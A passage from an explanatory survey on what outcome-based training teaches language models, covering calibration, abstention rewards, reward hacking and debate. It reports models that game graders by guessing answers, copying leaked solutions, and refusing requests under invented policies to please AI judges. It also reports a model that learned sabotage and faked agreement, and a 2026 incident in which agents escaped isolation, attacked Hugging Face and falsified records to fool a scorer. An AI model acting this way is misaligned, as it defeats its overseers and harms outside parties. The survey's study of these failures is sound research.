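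MuZero normally searches mainly among moves that a learned policy suggests. When Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all moves equally, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In pole balancing it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the real rules. The guidance had been keeping the search to moves for which the model was reliable. The network trained on shortest taxi routes had a similar weakness after detours.

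MuZero's model may still contain a good deal of information about the environment. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the board or screen from the model's internal state. In Go and the board game Gomoku, the reconstructed boards stayed accurate for a few simulated moves but were blurry after 20. The reconstructions were worse in three Atari games, although planning made up for some of the model's errors.

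The researchers trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, so the network may have kept some of the detail because training rewarded reconstruction. The decoder left out the ball in Breakout, but MuZero may still have tracked it. The ball covers so few pixels that omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error, even though a player must track it to stay in the game.

### Planning in Sokoban

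An agent can also learn to plan without being given a separate model of its world. As evidence, Richens and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bush and co-authors examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. An agent that only reacts to what is in front of it will often make such mistakes, so training should favour looking ahead.

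Studies of this kind use probes and edits, as the work on Othello-GPT did, so they can provide evidence that an agent uses what it has learned, which the theorem about general agents can't. The goal in Sokoban is always the same, but the walls and boxes are arranged differently in each puzzle. Variety in the situations an agent faces may therefore partly replace the variety in goals that the theorems assume.

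## Does reward for correct answers teach a model to know when it is unsure?

The simplest outcome-based training gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the grader never makes mistakes and the model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The guess would still earn more if the chance were only 1%.

If each wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so it is better to abstain. With a penalty of L for errors, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), or 75% here.

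Rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones favours a model that compares possible answers and gives the likeliest, but adds no reward for knowing how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and each correct answer earns 1 point. Without a penalty, it does best to answer everything, and it earns an average of 0.6 per question whether or not it can tell the two halves apart. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, a model that can tell them apart answers only the easy half and averages 0.3 per question, while one that can't does best to abstain every time and earns 0.

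### Facts that appear only once

Models start to make up answers before anyone rewards them for being right. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that this would happen even if every document in the training text were true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict. A predictor is calibrated if the things it considers 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. The argument has three steps:

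1. Some of the facts in the training text appear there exactly once. Their share is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new, a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that builds on an idea of Alan Turing's.
2. A calibrated predictor must therefore give new facts about that much probability in total.
3. The predictor can't tell which new statements are true. For a person whose birthday it has never seen, 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

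Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples that contain a fact's only appearance, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of examples and δ measures miscalibration. If 20% of birthdays appear once and the model is calibrated, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of at least 19%. A million examples guarantee only 8%.

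Training on text keeps δ small because a model that gave its more probable statements too much or too little total probability could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers other kinds of error. A language model can be used to classify statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. If this classifier often fails to separate valid statements from errors, a calibrated model must generate errors at roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Some of these errors come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

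The theorems do not prove that false answers are inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does simple sums and otherwise answers "I don't know" never makes anything up, although it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. The theorem about rare facts doesn't explain why models used to invent so many references, since most published papers are mentioned in many places. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this and suggest that limited model capacity might be one cause.

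*Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound gives no information once the training text is large enough, without a further assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts. Miao and Kearns's experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) showed the expected relationship between rare facts, calibration and false statements, but its strength varied considerably with the model and the data. The theorem is therefore better at explaining which facts models get wrong than at predicting their error rates.

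### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has only partly worked because developers choose models, data and methods based on scores from tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked the questions as usual, then again with an instruction never to abstain.

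| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Under the usual instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's lower score comes from abstaining, since it does slightly better when both models have to guess.

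The researchers also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions. But it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

A benchmark doesn't adjust a model's weights, so its incentive to guess can affect training only through developers' decisions. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how strong this effect is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that they name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but do not separate the two experimentally. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats approval from human raters as a separate possible cause.

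Some evaluations have since changed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience and FACTS as benchmarks that account for abstention in their scoring.

### Calibration after later training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the probability the base model assigned to an answer was close to how often answers with that probability were correct. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was much worse.

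One likely reason is that a model can earn more reward for correctness by making its output probabilities less calibrated. If answer A is 70% likely to be right and B 30%, a calibrated predictor gives them those probabilities, but a model earns the most reward by always outputting A. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can put most of a model's probability on a single output. The model may still have information about how uncertain A is. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites an earlier study in which models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the models' temperature, a single number that controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible outputs.

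Moon also compared successive stages of four openly published training recipes, in which models were trained first on example answers and then on preferences. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as the average probability of the chosen answer minus accuracy, was 9 percentage points higher after the preference stage than after the example-answer stage.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information it needed. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They then asked the model for both an answer and its confidence.

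Calibration error here is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar stated confidence. On HotpotQA, training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The improvement on HotpotQA came from the model's accuracy rising closer to its stated confidence, which was near 100% throughout. It does not mean that the model had learned when to doubt itself. A model that was 100% confident in every answer and right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's confidence was also useless for this. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher stated confidence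 50% of the time, counting ties as half.

Yet the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers contained information about its reliability that its stated confidence did not reflect. When Damani and colleagues ranked answers by those probabilities instead of by stated confidence, a right answer ranked above a wrong one 72% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that outcome-based training makes models too confident in their wrong answers. Damani and colleagues cite a study in which training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

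However, Damani and colleagues also cite two studies in which reasoning models became better calibrated by thinking for longer or examining their own reasoning, although one of these also found that deeper reasoning could increase overconfidence. When they asked their own HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the other questions fell from 0.46 to 0.39. GPT-5-mini often abstains, which also shows that current training methods don't inevitably make models overconfident, though we can't tell from the scores which part of its training was responsible.

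### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that also scores confidence. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The squared error is called the Brier score and, like cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

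p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and the reward is then p². An answer with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.09 on average if the model states 30% confidence, 0 if it states 0%, and −0.4 if it states 100%. Because p² increases with p, the model still maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

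Scoring a model only on its confidence would not favor correct answers. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average squared error is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that its answer is correct. That error is 0.21 for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct but zero for one that is certainly wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

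Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always stop a model from giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Suppose the model uses the logarithmic score, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The model would then give its best answer only when that answer had at least about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that adding a correctness reward works with any bounded proper scoring rule, provided correctness has enough weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions for a wider class of rewards.

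The table compares this reward with ordinary training on HotpotQA. For the middle row, the researchers trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
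| Reward for right answers, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the new reward, the model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 69% of the time on HotpotQA. This matters because calibration error alone can be misleading. A model that always stated 63% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have no calibration error, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

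A model trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics problems with the new reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one, at almost the same accuracy. The model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

Ma and colleagues separate the objectives of accuracy and calibration because they argue that the two conflict during training. Damani and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best possible output, not how training reaches it. The squared reward also gives a model little for progress on hard questions. Raising its chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the ordinary reward but only 0.0075 to the squared one. In practice, the conflict seems avoidable. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains the confidence estimate directly instead of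 through trial and error, and reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in mathematics and programming.

### What should "I don't know" earn?

Other researchers leave out the confidence number and reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training method samples several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If one of two replies is "I don't know" and the other is false, *TruthRL* scores the abstention higher, so abstaining becomes more likely. Ordinary training gives both replies 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

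*TIAR* (2026) points out that these values make abstaining the better choice when the chance of being right is below 50%, a threshold that may be too low for medical advice and too high for brainstorming. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the reward for abstaining adjustable. If that reward is *a*, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2, so a reward of 0.5 raises the threshold to 75%.

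*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. A model could then earn the maximum reward by never answering, but after this training Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of factual questions from PopQA and 27.5% of difficult science questions from GPQA. According to the paper, keeping the answers it was confident about let the model earn more reward with the least change to its behaviour.

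Penalties for errors can also stop a model from learning. Suppose a model begins with a 20% chance of solving a type of problem, which practice could raise to 80%. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, each attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes abstention more likely. Once every sampled reply is an abstention, they all earn 0 and none is better than the average, so the model never gets the practice. *KARL* (2026) describes this collapse in experiments. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives it mathematically and calls its results a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors.

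That proposal also includes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 test, four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the stated penalty rose. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

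Moon tested smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by telling them how much credit they would get for abstaining. The wording of the prompt affected how often they abstained much more than the stakes did. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

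Poor estimates of their own reliability can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked them whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the stated threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to decide according to the stated threshold, but it did not consistently follow thresholds that were not in its training.

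## What does a model learn to track when its grader can be fooled?

A reward for right answers favours accuracy only as far as the grader can tell which answers are right. A test suite may leave out an important case, and an AI judge may accept a fluent argument with a false step. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the intended task.

### Facts about the task and facts about the check

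In outcome-based training, reward depends only on whether the output passes the check. Knowing more about the task can therefore raise a model's reward only by helping its output pass, while information about the check, such as which cases it covers, is directly relevant to the reward.

Suppose a model is learning to write software, and in 10% of its tasks the developers have accidentally left a copy of the solution where the model can find it. The model can solve a share p of the tasks by itself. It scores p on average if it never looks for a copy, and 0.1 + 0.9p if it always looks and copies whenever it can.

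| Share the model can solve itself | Reward if it never looks | Reward if it always looks | Share of that reward from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 53% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 100% |

Looking for copies adds 0.1(1 − p), so it helps most on tasks the model can't do. If a task is impossible, only knowledge about the check can help the model earn reward.

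A rare flaw still leaves an incentive to get better at the task. A model that always looks for copies gains 0.72 by improving from 10% to 90%, compared with 0.80 for one that never looks. The danger is that copying is often much easier to learn than programming.

### Three possible results of training

A model that earns high reward from a flawed grader may have learned to do the task. It may instead have learned a habit that the grader happens to reward, such as ending every answer with a certain phrase. Or it may have a working model of the grader, meaning that it has information about how the grader assigns reward and uses it to choose its outputs. Models of all three kinds can earn the same reward during training, but they should behave differently if the grader changes.

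| What training produced | A new grader without the flaw, model not told | Model learns what the new grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Still passes | Output stays the same |
| A habit that happens to pass | Fails | Output stays the same and still fails |
| A working model of the grader | Fails | Output changes to suit the new grader |

In practice, the results can be harder to interpret. A habit of exploiting a grader's flaw can survive a change of grader if the new one has the same flaw, so passing one new check doesn't prove that a model does the task. A model that changes its output after being told what a grader rewards may only be following instructions. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's o3 largely avoided this second problem because it used invented documents, not a request, to change the model's beliefs about its grader.

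### Answers that fit

The simplest check compares a final answer with a known solution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how often models pass such a check without working out the answer. They count a correct solution as "solution hacking" if the model searches, guesses or relies on memory at an essential step where the problem calls for a derivation.

In one example, the model had to find the longest possible tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. Its answer was right, but nothing it wrote ruled out a different formula that gives the same results for those three small cases.

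Another case in the paper is less clear. The problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, tested numbers near 200,162 and found the primes. The paper treats this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But no two sets of primes have the same product, so a set that multiplies to the given number must be the right answer. The model had good grounds for its answer, even though it bypassed the skill the problem was meant to test.

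A panel of AI models looked for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It also checked solutions to a separate set of easy problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. On the hard problems, the share of answers counted as correct that were reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. These figures are rough, because on 300 solutions that human experts had also labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they had cleared.

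The rise with difficulty fits the argument from the objective, since guessing helps most when the model can't derive the answer. The form of the answer also seems to matter. The shortcut rate was 16% on a hard physics benchmark and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and test than formulas.

They also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were correct and used no shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the drop in accuracy came from losing correct answers that had used shortcuts.

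A milder version of the instruction told the models that credit depended on how they had obtained the answer, which reduced shortcuts to 12.6%. A plain list of forbidden methods reduced them to 10.5%, so ordinary obedience explains the drop to 12.6% as well as adaptation to a new grader does.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning causes the shortcuts, because under a reward for matching answers, a guess that fits always earns more than giving up. They did not train any models to test this. Their comparison of successive releases does not fit well with a simple version of the conjecture, in which more training of this kind produces more shortcuts. The shortcut rate fell with each new GPT and Gemini model they compared. In the Claude Opus series, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions and then rose to 35.2%. But newer models can also solve more of the problems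 outright, which would hide any increase in shortcuts caused by the training.

### Copied solutions

Training logs provide more direct evidence. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on several kinds of computer work at once, including adding features to existing software. Some of the software environments still contained the code the model was supposed to write, for instance in old build files. In one early run, the model used this leaked code in 12.33% of its attempts at these tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

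These two figures imply that at most 29% of attempts earned any reward. In an initial screening, another model failed all eight attempts at 83% of the tasks. When tasks are this hard, a leak that the model uses in one attempt out of eight can supply nearly half of the successes it learns from. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering.

This shows that training rewarded copying, but not whether the model understood in general how its work was checked. Looking through old build files could be a habit that had worked before. One could test this by removing the leaks and seeing whether the model starts searching for other weaknesses in the check or keeps looking in the same places.

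Learning to hack can also change behaviour unrelated to the check. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and co-authors gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic where those hacks worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the research project itself. Further training on human feedback in ordinary chats made it behave well there, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

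One remedy was to say in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Both versions earned reward by cheating the same kind of test, so the reward alone did not determine what they learned. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to cheat in general, while one that cheats with permission learns only a way to do the task. The researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model would have discovered them through training alone.

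### When the grader is a language model

Many tasks, such as writing a story or giving medical advice, have no answer key, so developers often use another language model to grade the responses, sometimes with a rubric (a written list of criteria). These model graders are cheaper than human raters but, like them, can be misled.

Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* on school-level word problems, where the true answers are known. The judge received a problem and a solution but not the true answer, and no critic pointed out mistakes. The reward was the judge's confidence that the final answer was correct. Wang trained two small models against a range of judges, in twelve pairings. The table gives results for the larger model (1.5 billion parameters) after 150 training steps.

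| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 judge, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| True answers | no judge | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. One judge, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, ended up accepting every answer from the smaller model, though only 2% were correct. On a larger set of problems, training on the true answers improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.4 points. Training on the true answers didn't clearly improve the smaller model, so its failure to improve can't be blamed on the judges.

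The accepted mistakes were usually ordinary-looking solutions. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer. The model didn't need an internal model of the judge to produce such mistakes, because training only had to make whichever answers the judge accepted more common.

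Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less (a correlation of −0.69 across the twelve pairings). It is less clear what determines how quickly a judge is fooled. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the bigger advantage over the model it graded was fooled after about 26 steps and the other after about 90. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as one view holds, hacking starts sooner when the judge's advantage is smaller. With only twelve pairings, Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of its advantage over the model.

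Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a weakness in a judge to study how a model finds it. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus if the answer had an irrelevant feature (certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format). This let the researchers track the two scores separately while training a model with 4 billion parameters.

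They tested each of the four features on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. Self-praise on the health questions did the most damage. After that run, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

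In six of the eight runs, the model began hacking, at anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps and compared the odds that a good answer had the feature with the odds that a bad one did. In the three runs where this ratio was above 0.9, hacking began by step 116. In the three where it was lower, hacking began after step 300. Training reinforces good answers along with any feature that often appears in them, so a feature that appears mostly in bad answers starts at a disadvantage. In the remaining two runs, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

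We would expect a habit to develop this way. A model that could predict how its grader scores answers would not need to find the feature by chance, because it could infer that the feature would raise its score and try it deliberately.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that give a score immediately with judges that write out their reasoning first, which might seem harder to fool. The researchers took OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges of both kinds to imitate its scores. The reasoning judges also learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. The researchers then trained other models against each kind of judge and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

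Models trained against non-reasoning judges soon scored higher with those judges and lower with gpt-oss-120b. Models trained against reasoning judges scored very well with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. The same strategy worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On a creative writing test graded by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model beat its reference opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

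So passing a new grader can be misleading evidence. If we judged this model only by how well its scores transferred to GPT-4.1, we would wrongly conclude that it had become an excellent writer. The experiment also doesn't establish that it had an internal model of its judges, since one strategy that exploits a weakness several judges share would produce the same scores.

Ordinary tests of the judges would not have predicted any of this. After their own training, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers. But such a set contains few of the judge-exploiting answers that training a model against the judge later produces.

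### Agents that investigated their scorer

The clearest evidence of models reasoning about a grader comes from an incident during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

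The evaluation's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks did much of the early work on cheating. Within hours they found a general method for working out the hidden strings. But they had read the paper describing the evaluation and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the string improperly, so they spent the next few days trying to defeat this second check. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared credentials.

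OpenAI had not implemented the second check. According to METR, the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the strings they already had.

This gives some support to the claim that training against fallible graders rewards accurate beliefs about them, because it shows agents placing a high value on facts about the scorer. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running, when the information could help only other agents. One agent estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own result in more than 20%, so it abandoned the attempt. We would expect this from a model that forms beliefs about its grader and uses them to decide what to do, and it goes well beyond a habit that happens to pass.

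However, the central belief was false and harmful. The agents took it from a published paper, so it is weak evidence of what they had learned in training. At most, they may have learned to investigate whatever grader they face, which wouldn't stop them from being wrong about a particular one. Unlike a model in training, they didn't receive a series of rewards during the evaluation from which they could discover their mistake.

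The agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in hiding their written reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. OpenAI tries to avoid using that reasoning to assign reward, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about it. If so, they had learned something accurate about their usual graders and applied it to a grader they had imagined. METR also mentions other explanations, such as the agents' reading of the paper.

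These findings warrant caution because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld details about the training of the main model involved. Nobody compared that model with a similar one trained on better checks. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late snapshots from one training run, which provides better evidence about the effect of training.

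### Checks that are hard to fool

Checking results can still be a good way to reward truth. In Wang's experiment, replacing the judges with the true answers was enough to make the larger model more accurate. Training with automatic checks and other task graders raised the average score of the main model in *Maco-RL* from 43.6 to 60.1 across five benchmarks, despite the leaks in the early run. The evidence in this section concerns the gap between a check and what it is supposed to measure, and for some tasks that gap can be made very small.

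Mathematical proof is the clearest case in which learning to predict the grader is nearly the same as learning to track the truth. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It rejects a proof with a missing step, even if the writing is fluent and the conclusion is correct. A model that learned the checker's rules in order to exploit them would therefore be learning which proofs are valid.

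AI systems have produced major results under this kind of check. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Running thousands of agents against an ordinary judge would also give them thousands of chances to find an error the judge overlooks, whereas more attempts against a sound proof checker only make it more likely that one of them is right.

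A checker can filter proofs as well as reward them, so we can't tell from the published results how much of the models' ability came from training on verified proofs. A system could produce thousands of bad proofs for every good one, and the proof that passed the checker would still be correct.

The checker also verifies only what its users have stated formally. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime. A model could then earn full reward with a trivial but valid proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean.

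A model can produce a valid proof and still describe it inaccurately. OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. A proof checker's result does not depend on the credits, so a reward based on that result gives a model no reason to get them right.

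## Why might a debate favour the side that is right?

A person reviewing a long contract or a large piece of software can't examine every line. A proof checker can do this for a proof of any length, but nobody knows how to state most such review tasks in a formal language. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second model look for mistakes, so that the person has to check only the point in dispute.

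### The game

In the simplest version of debate, the two models first state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one model gains, the other loses.

Suppose two models debate where you should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that decides between the two places, not a full comparison of them.

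The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a model that gives a false answer will lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so the best strategy is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

### A false line in a long calculation

Suppose one model, the proponent, presents the result of a calculation with a million lines, each of which follows from the one before. One line is false. The judge can check any single line but has no time to check them all. The other model, the critic, can still lead the judge to the mistake:

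1. The proponent states the value at line 500,000.
2. The critic says which half contains a mistake. If the middle value is wrong, the mistake is in the first half. If it is right, the second half can't lead from it to the stated result.
3. The proponent states the value in the middle of that half, and the critic chooses again.

Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, only one line is left after 20 rounds, and the judge checks it. If the whole calculation is correct, the critic loses because there is no false line to lead the judge to.

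The critic needs to know the correct values to choose the right half each time. If it guessed, it would reach the false line only about once in a million debates, so almost all of its reward depends on tracking the truth.

The method fails if the steps involve chance. A proponent could describe 100 coin tosses that all come up heads. Each toss is plausible, so the critic can't point to a false one, but the overall result is almost impossible.

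### What the complexity results assume

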